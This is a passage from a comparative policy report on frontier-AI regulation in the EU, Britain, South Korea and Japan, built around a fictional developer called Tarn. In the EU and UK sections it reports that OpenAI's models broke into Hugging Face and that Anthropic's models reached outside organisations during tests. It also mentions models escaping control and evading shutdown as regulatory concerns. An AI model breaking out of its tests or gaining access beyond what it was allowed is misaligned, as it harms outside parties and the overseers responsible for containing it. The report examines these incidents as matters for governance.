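These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that mainly postponed a different part of the Act. The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While the package was under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect enforcement against developers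 of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text of the article on information requests, marks no amendment. A month after the package passed, officials were still questioning developers about their Article 55 duties.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these duties. For the first year it could only ask for cooperation, which became awkward in spring 2026, when European institutions wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic did not have to provide access to Mythos, but Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European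 Commission’s AI Office* reports that it did offer access to the cybersecurity agency.

The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Detailed rules on evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

| Power | What it allows | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
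|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand safety documents and other information by a deadline | More than 30 companies in August; further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic reported in October |
| Evaluate | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it | None announced |
| Restrict | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to limit, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

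The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that host it. They can also ask for everything the developer's own staff can see, and make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. American government testers get comparable access only if the developer agrees.

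The same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market in an emergency, even before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must first provisionally find that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. In the American export case, by contrast, the Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic included no reason. The Commission would have to establish that Tarn had broken the Act, so Tarn would not have to prove in advance that its model was safe, as a licence applicant would.

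A fine takes longer because the Commission first sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. Three per cent of turnover exceeds €15 million once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A developer of that size risks a fine roughly fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation, and one with a turnover of €20 billion risks €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

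### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name the companies. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, an AFP report in The Star (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties.

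In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

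On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss models escaping control. The panel's 60 independent experts advise the Office on evaluation methods and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 case for licensing, as a member.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

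Any case would have to address the Act's research exemption. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In October some lawyers argued that this exemption covered the tests, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

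The text supports arguments on both sides. The duty in *Article 55*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a generation that OpenAI launched on 9 July. If Sol was on sale in the EU when it took part, OpenAI would struggle to call it a research model, although another model in the attack was unreleased. Both companies could also point out that the incidents happened before the Commission's power to fine began.

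The Office has few people for such arguments. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. A Pour Demain report, cited by Lawfare, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outsiders may provide some help, as the Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

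### How the Code of Practice came about

The Act states the duties broadly, and a Code of Practice supplies the details. The Commission began drafting it in September 2024 with nearly a thousand participants, including developers, other businesses, academics and campaign groups. Independent experts, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment and held separate workshops with developers. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties took effect.

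Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. If Tarn signed, it would write a safety framework, set in advance the level of risk it considers unacceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each new model around its launch. It would have to report a serious cyber-attack involving its model within five days of learning of it. As in California, Tarn would set many of its own limits, but in Europe a regulator would read the reasoning behind them and could demand access to the model to check that reasoning.

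Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while other developers must convince the Office by other means. By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No Chinese developer was on that first list. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission said that most of the developers with systemic-risk duties had signed.

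According to the theory, this is roughly how a coordinated economy would regulate. But the process is less like German standard-setting than it looks. The Commission, not an industry association, organised the talks, and academics wrote the text. The most important companies were American rivals with no European association to hold them to the result. When Meta stayed out, it lost little more than a convenient way of proving compliance.

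Elsewhere in the Act, the EU left more of the detail on high-risk systems to Europe's standards bodies than it did for frontier models, as a coordinated economy would. Those standards were not ready in time, and the Commission originally proposed tying the postponement of the high-risk rules to their progress. The EU produced its rules for frontier models faster by relying less on the institutions that, according to the theory, give coordinated economies their advantage. Administrative habit could also explain the Act's general design, which follows the EU's older product laws.

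### Mistral and the fight of 2023

Europe's own developers had tried to keep such duties out of the Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for binding rules on foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected, and negotiations between Parliament and the member governments stalled. In a joint paper, the three governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish information about their models, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

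Mistral was then about seven months old. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products instead of models, and one of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha, which had just announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch and SAP, raised similar objections in Germany. President Emmanuel Macron had promised €500 million in June to create French AI champions, so France had this goal before its ministers fought for Mistral's position in Brussels.

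Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. It kept binding duties, so the three governments lost on their main demand, but they won several concessions. The heavier duties began only at 10²⁵ training operations, which very few models, none of them European, had reached by then. Open models below that level were exempt from most of the documentation. Codes of practice, which the three had asked for, would supply the details, but breaking the underlying duties could now lead to fines. Macron still complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer be able to invent.

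In February 2024, less than four weeks after the member governments approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Some members of Parliament asked whether Mistral's campaign for European independence had also served an American company. The deal proves little about Mistral's motives, since the investment was small and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. But it shows that a national champion's interests can quickly diverge from the ones its government thought it was defending.

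Mistral's success may also have been temporary, because its models grew. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, has 123 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, it would have reached the EU threshold after this many training tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.23 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³

That is about 14 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which came out the same month, on about 15 trillion, so Mistral may well have crossed the EU threshold. Schwab and colleagues place Mistral's models below California's threshold of 10²⁶, based on estimated compute. Mistral can therefore face heavier duties in the EU than in California.

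In July 2025 Mistral joined more than 40 European companies in asking the EU to suspend parts of the Act for two years, but within days it said it would sign the Code. That October, *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described Mistral and two American developers as exposed to legal risk, after a Dutch privacy regulator's findings about chatbots' election advice appeared to reveal early breaches of the Act.

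### Who bears the burden

Strict rules may be easy for Europe to adopt because they mostly bind foreign companies. The European Commission describes models with systemic risk as the work of "a handful of companies", and most of those are American. The events of 2023 support this explanation. Once governments had developers of their own to protect, they asked for codes without penalties, and they accepted binding duties together with a threshold that those developers had not reached.

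One reply to the sceptic is that the threshold is the same for everyone. Article 2 applies to companies "irrespective of" where they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A fixed threshold cannot favour Mistral for long if Mistral keeps building larger models. But the Commission can adjust the threshold, and an increase timed to spare a European developer would be strong evidence for the sceptic's view.

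Europeans can also lose access to a product. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new versions of its Llama models that could process images. It blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main objection was to privacy law. The work of writing safety reports falls mostly on developers abroad, but Europeans would bear much of the burden if the AI Office ordered a developer to withdraw a model. The developer would lose some revenue, and every European hospital or software company that relied on the model would have to replace it.

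So far the Office has shown little sign of treating foreign firms more harshly than European ones, contrary to one of the predictions about outsiders. Its August requests went to European companies too, and its closer interest in OpenAI and Anthropic followed break-ins that both had admitted. A better test would come if a Mistral model escaped from its developer's computers.

### Whether the rules change models elsewhere

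The EU's 2018 privacy law, the GDPR, led companies far beyond Europe to rebuild their systems for storing and processing personal data to meet European standards. They then had no economic reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. Schwab and colleagues summarise the two main positions in the dispute over whether the AI Act will have one.

Christoph (2026), in *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect*, argues that companies can vary their compliance with the AI Act by market. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and others the minimum. Producing two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model. Christoph allows that frontier models could be an exception, since reducing their risks may eventually require changing the model itself. This would hold only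 if the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

Iradukunda (2025), writing for the ILINA Program, a research group focused on AI safety and the Global South, thinks the exception already applies because the Code's safety measures concern the model rather than the products built on it. Making a separate model for each market would be so expensive, Iradukunda argues, that the Code becomes the minimum standard worldwide for the companies that sign it.

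Tarn's case suggests that each is right about different measures. The filter that blocks hacking requests is separate software, so Tarn could switch it off for customers in Brazil and withhold its safety report from them too. But if Tarn removed instructions for making pathogens from its training data, every customer would get the altered model. Tarn would also have to protect the weights against thieves everywhere, because a copy stolen from any data centre is equally dangerous. Tests are an intermediate case. Tarn would run them once and know the results wherever it sold the model, but nothing would oblige it to act on them outside the EU.

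In the 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that the EU can enforce the rules at all, because it has repeatedly delayed the Act and enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Leicht thinks that technology regulation used to work across borders partly because few people outside the field paid attention, and that those conditions no longer hold. Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers would do better to govern how people use the models.

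Critics are right that the high-risk rules were delayed, but the powers over frontier models took effect on the planned date, and the Office used one of them within three weeks. Doubts about whether the EU would resist political pressure are harder to answer. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminate against American companies. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case the following month, so such threats do not always work. But a competition fine leaves the product on sale. No European official has yet ordered an American developer to withdraw a frontier model, and an attempt to do so would probably bring the Commission far more pressure from both Washington and European customers.

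## United Kingdom: testing by agreement and the dispute over legal powers

Britain has no law on frontier AI, but its government runs one of the best-known laboratories for testing it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) examines advanced models with the developer's agreement, often before release. In 2026 members of both houses of Parliament pressed for legal powers to back up these tests. Ministers resisted a general duty, mainly because they feared developers would keep their newest models from Britain.

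### What the institute can do

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Developers had agreed at a summit that month to let governments test their models before release. But Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a committee of MPs found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

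The institute has since had more success. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. It publishes some of its testing tools, which safety non-profits around the world now use, and it has recruited able engineers for less than companies would pay them. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The institute employs more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026).

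Hacking is one of the abilities the institute measures. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that two OpenAI tools completed its hardest hacking test in five hours. Once models can complete that test, the institute needs a harder one to measure how much more capable the next model is.

Developers cooperate voluntarily. The institute cannot require them to provide a model, to give access before launch or to fix the problems its testers find. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that its early access has been under threat.

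Hall and Soskice's account of Britain suggested that companies would hesitate to make such agreements with a government strong enough to go back on them. Several have done so anyway, perhaps partly because the institute has no power to fine them for what it finds. Other parts of the government could still use the test results to justify a law.

### The Lords amendments

The first serious attempt to create legal powers used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules requiring operators of essential services and some digital companies to protect their networks. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows what members of the House of Lords had proposed by 21 August.

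Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed "red lines" for AI products that count as digital services under the bill. The red lines included evading shutdown, self-replication, attacks on critical infrastructure and help with weapons of mass destruction. A company would have to show that its product could not cross them, and the institute would have to assess and approve the product before anyone could offer it in Britain.

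This would have been licensing, with a very strict standard and the burden of proof on the developer. Tarn, the fictional developer, has a model that can break into servers and a filter that blocks most requests to do so. To win approval, Tarn would have had to show that its product was "not capable" of such attacks, and no amount of testing can prove that every possible wording will fail. The last red line also covered any other capability found to compromise important networks, so Tarn could not have known in advance everything it had to rule out. It was also unclear which products the clause would cover, and Kidron tabled a separate amendment to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service included chatbots.

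A second proposal, from Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, and would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. Companies would have to install the equipment needed to comply and hold regular exercises. Those that failed to do so could face prosecution and up to two years in prison. Unlike the red lines, this proposal would not have delayed any launch, but shutting down a data centre in Britain would not stop an attack by the same model running abroad.

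Pressure on the government grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what companies had to report after such an incident and whether their voluntary commitments were still enough. She set a two-week deadline for an answer in her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

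Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that British law does not target those who create AI systems. It found that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their products. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

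### The government's own clause

Narayan went further in a statement on 12 October, saying that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own technology. Narayan also promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said ministers would consider using the cyber bill to protect essential services from new threats.

The next day MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the institute. Just before that, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the same hearing about the safety concerns that led them to leave, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

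On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would settle the details through secondary legislation after consulting the industry.

In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece on the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) describes what appears to be the same clause very differently. Smith writes that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that did not comply. The two descriptions are compatible if the first gives the clause's purpose and Smith's gives the widest use ministers could make of it.

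The power would apply to foreign developers through their British customers. If an electricity company built its control software on Tarn's model, officials could treat Tarn as a critical supplier to an essential service, even if Tarn had no office in Britain. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament would probably have only one real chance to examine it.

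If Smith is right about its scope, the clause would allow ministers to mandate testing but would not oblige them to. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was still before Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Ten gaps

By then MPs had asked for much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises the institute but points out that it is not a regulator. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees new models before release or learns of incidents, or that anything happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

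The report names ten gaps in the British system. Matching them to instruments, as the right-hand column does, is an inference.

| Gap named by the committee | Closest instrument |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Any binding rule would need one |
| No legal power to obtain models | Mandated testing |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Mandated testing or outside audits |
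| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Licensing of development, or binding security rules |
| No proof of safety before release | Mandated testing, or licensing if officials can reject the proof |
| No compulsory incident reports | Disclosure duty |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Orders to limit or withdraw it |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights | Mandated testing or licensing |
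| Inadequate liability and redress | Liability |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Employment law, in support of disclosure |

The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, so the report is more than an opposition attack on the government. It makes recommendations on every gap and suggests combining five approaches:

- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
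- a framework of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety.

A general duty to prevent harm would avoid one weakness of Kidron's red lines, because a developer would not have to prove a model incapable of every listed danger. However, a court or regulator would then have to decide how much prevention was enough.

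Prime Minister Andy Burnham took up some of these ideas on 30 November. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces his exchange with Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee. Burnham read from a letter the institute had sent the day before. In it, the institute warned, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

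Burnham then set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Transparency includes rapid reporting of incidents, and independent verification could mean placing outside experts inside AI companies. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation, which Britain would lead when it took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He did not announce a British law to enforce them.

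### The loss-of-access argument

On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected such a law. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. It was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear, as Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports. His case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies build frontier models abroad.
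2. If Britain imposed a binding duty, it might lose access to those models.
3. Without access, Britain would be less able to understand the risks or defend itself.
4. Agreement therefore gives Britain more safety than a law would.

The first premise is largely true. Reynolds said that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). Byrne's committee also found that firms based in those two countries develop most of the leading models. This means only that Britain cannot easily control how companies build the models, and it can still make rules about selling them.

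The second premise is harder to assess because it covers two kinds of access. One is the institute's early access to unreleased models, which officials fear it could lose because of a new regulator, according to a Guardian story cited by Constantin. The other is British customers' ability to buy a model once it is on sale. A developer might stop voluntarily sharing early versions with the institute but keep selling to British banks and hospitals.

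On the second kind, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. In the EU, where evaluation of the most advanced models is compulsory, the figure was 11 per cent. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference, it would have affected only 4 releases in every 100, and privacy and competition law may account for some of those. Britain has no frontier AI law, so most of the British delays had other causes. But the British market is smaller than the EU's, so a developer would lose less by leaving it.

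The American government might object to a British testing law even if the developers did not. Its own testing centre, which also has voluntary agreements, is supposed to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules, and President Trump has threatened tariffs over digital regulation. A testing law could therefore harm other parts of Britain's trade. But the institute's good relations with a developer do not protect Britain from American government decisions either. The American export order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models, even though Britain had passed no testing law and its institute had helped to test Fable.

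The third premise is right about defence. Criminals abroad could attack a British hospital with a model that the hospital's security staff could not use. For the same reason, withdrawing a dangerous product from Britain would reduce some risks much less than others.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on how much safer a law would make Britain if developers stayed, and on how likely they are to leave. Suppose agreement gives a protection of 1, a binding duty gives *L* if Britain keeps its access, and losing access leaves it with nothing. With a probability *p* of losing access, the law is better if:

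(1 − *p*) × *L* > 1

If a law would double the protection, it is worth passing if the chance of losing access is below one half. If it would add only a tenth, the chance must be below about 9 per cent. The loss of access would probably be only partial, because some developers would stay, and this strengthens the case for the law.

Reynolds and Byrne seem to disagree about both numbers. Reynolds emphasises the danger of losing access, while the committee doubts that testing is much use when nobody can act on the results. For example, the institute could report that OpenAI's tools had beaten the hacking test, but it had no legal power to keep them off the market.

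The government's position is also less consistent than Reynolds made it sound. If its October clause is as broad as Smith says, ministers were seeking power to require tests seven weeks before Reynolds argued against a legal duty. They could reply that the clause concerns threats to essential services and would let them decide when to use it, whereas a general duty would apply to every frontier model. But a company that fears British regulators could worry about either.

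### Setting terms for sale

In response to Reynolds, Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries do this for imported cars and medicines without controlling the factories that make them, and the EU does it for AI models.

The approach works best for duties that a developer can meet at the point of sale, such as supplying a model for testing or reporting incidents that affect British customers. It works less well for the committee's fourth gap, on training and internal use. The Hugging Face attack came from a test inside OpenAI, and one of the models involved was not on sale anywhere. Parliament could make good internal security a condition of selling in Britain, but British officials would struggle to check it without the developer's help. Open models are also hard to cover, because a Chinese company can publish the weights without selling anything in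 Britain, and users can then copy them from one another.

Reynolds argued that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. This would be a strong objection to Kidron's approval scheme, which few developers could have satisfied, but it is weaker against a duty to provide access that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already give voluntarily. These companies would lose the right to refuse, but their testing costs need not rise much. The main drawback might be less candour, because a developer that now hands over a version without safeguards and explains where it expects trouble could limit itself to what the law demands.

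A law could reduce that danger by keeping the institute separate from any regulator and restricting how officials use what it learns. It could also apply the duty only to developers that refuse a reasonable request, while the others continue testing by agreement. Neither design would help if the US government objected to the law itself.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is hard to reconcile with the claim that frontier models are built abroad, because it was founded in London in 2010 and has its headquarters there, though Google has owned it since 2014. Smith writes that Britain does not have its own developer of general-purpose models, which is accurate if a company's nationality depends on its owner but doubtful if it depends on where its researchers work.

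Google DeepMind's status as a British champion is just as uncertain. When the committee announced its October hearing, it listed the company with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as one of "four hyper-scalers" and gave no sign of treating it as a home firm. Reynolds's case did not rest on protecting London's AI jobs, the reason one would expect a minister to give for sparing a champion. Britain's refusal to pass a law is consistent with protecting Google DeepMind, but ministers would have the same reason to refuse if the company did not exist.

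A company's nationality is a poor guide to its ties to the British government. Anthropic, an American developer with no British parent, recruited Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, for a global lobbying role. Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

If Britain did pass a law, its courts could reach Google DeepMind more easily than its American competitors because the company has staff and offices in London. The strictest rules on training and internal use could therefore fall hardest on the lab that Britain has most reason to keep. Google could respond by moving work to California. But if the US Commerce Department sent Google an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June, Google DeepMind's British researchers would count as foreigners and might need an American licence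 to use a model they had helped to build.

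## South Korea and Japan: similar economies, different instruments

South Korea and Japan, like Britain, depend mostly on frontier models built abroad, but their parliaments passed very different laws. In December 2024 the Korean National Assembly voted to impose binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable models. In May 2025 the Japanese parliament passed a law that relies on guidance and contains no fines.

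South Korea's and Japan's economies developed in similar ways. Ministries in both countries steered credit and investment towards chosen industries for decades, and large business groups still have close ties to officials. Yet the two governments chose different instruments for steering frontier AI developers, which suggests that economic institutions alone don't determine the choice.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

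South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, it regulates the safety of "high-performance" AI, transparency about generative AI, and "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as hiring, loans and medical devices. The rest of the Act is mostly industrial policy. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's article list (2026), 17 articles concern the development of AI technology and the industry, while six cover transparency, safety, high-impact AI and foreign companies' local representatives.

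Article 32 contains the safety duties. A developer it covers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents. It must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, as the trade site ZDNet Korea reports, but it does not need the minister's approval to launch. Article 32 does not prescribe particular tests, whereas the EU requires adversarial testing. Schwab and colleagues treat risk assessment and model evaluation as separate areas of governance, and the Korean duty is mainly one of risk assessment.

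South Korea's penalties are small. Officials prefer to order a correction first and fine only companies that don't comply, up to 30 million won, according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. That is about $20,000, a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation.

During a grace period of at least a year, the ministry will generally neither investigate nor impose these fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The duties still apply. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry had rejected calls to suspend them.

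Suppose Tarn, the fictional developer, is Canadian and has no office in Korea. It must appoint a local representative to deal with the government on its behalf if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of a million Korean users a day. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named both companies as likely to need one, though the US agency notes that the duty applies only to companies without an address or business office in Korea.

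Companies and lawyers still disagree about whom the Act covers. In October 2026 the main big-business federation asked for 19 changes and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as a service for customers, the newspaper Busan Ilbo reported. Eighteen days later a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, warned that, on the opposite reading, a bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so does not have to tell applicants about the software. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) also quotes a parliamentary researcher who thinks the Act does too little to divide liability between a model's developer and the company that operates it.

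### Which models the threshold covers

Article 32 applies only to a system that was trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the American 10²⁶ standard as a reason for the compute threshold.

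The three models that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ in May 2026 are all American and date from 2025, so they may no longer count as state of the art. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly are state of the art, but outsiders cannot confirm how much computation their training used. Officials are not known to have announced that Article 32 covers any particular model.

Korean models are probably exempt for now. SK Telecom's A.X K2 is among the largest, with 688 billion parameters. If it used all of them for every token, it would reach the threshold after this many training tokens:

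10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 6.88 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.4 × 10¹³

That is 24 trillion tokens, which is a lot but possible. Like most models of its size, though, A.X K2 probably uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, and if it used a tenth of them, it would need 240 trillion tokens.

*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, criticises compute thresholds as blunt and proposes judging systems by their performance instead. The second and third conditions partly answer this objection because they exempt large but harmless models, but the law still misses a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

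### A contest to build the national model

The Korean government also wants domestic companies to build frontier models. Its AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, and securing AI models is one of the plan's twelve strategic areas.

The Ministry of Science and ICT pursues this goal through a contest. It picked five teams in August 2025 and dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined through an additional call, according to 정 (2026), in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*. In the second round, which ended on 18 August 2026, the ministry scored the four teams in three ways. The figures come from 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*.

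| Part of the evaluation | Maximum points | Average score | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, while Motif was eliminated even though its model had done very well on global benchmarks. The vice-minister attributed the elimination to Motif's poor usability score (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). This was possible because a team could lose more points with users than the gap between the best and worst benchmark scores.

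None of the three parts is specifically about safety, though the experts may have considered it. The contest mainly rewards capable models that people want to use. The ministry will give the remaining teams more Nvidia B200 chips. According to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026), LG wants to match the global leaders by building much larger models, SK Telecom is concentrating on tools that other Korean companies can share, and Upstage plans to reach the public through the web portal Daum.

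The contest may change before it produces a winner. On 31 August Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chair of the presidential AI strategy council, said officials should review whether the contest still served its purpose and could narrow the gap with frontier models.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's law imposes far fewer duties. Under Article 7, companies that develop, provide or use AI products "must cooperate" with government measures (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, 2025). The practical effect of this duty depends on the measures. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, and it published these guidelines on 19 December 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes them as promoting voluntary, risk-based governance.

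Under Article 16, the government collects information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then gives guidance or advice. If criminals used Tarn's model to attack a hospital in Osaka, officials could study the attack and advise Tarn to improve its filter. The government's AI headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, could also ask Tarn for help under Article 25, which lets it request cooperation from anyone when it considers this particularly necessary. Tarn would pay no fine if it refused.

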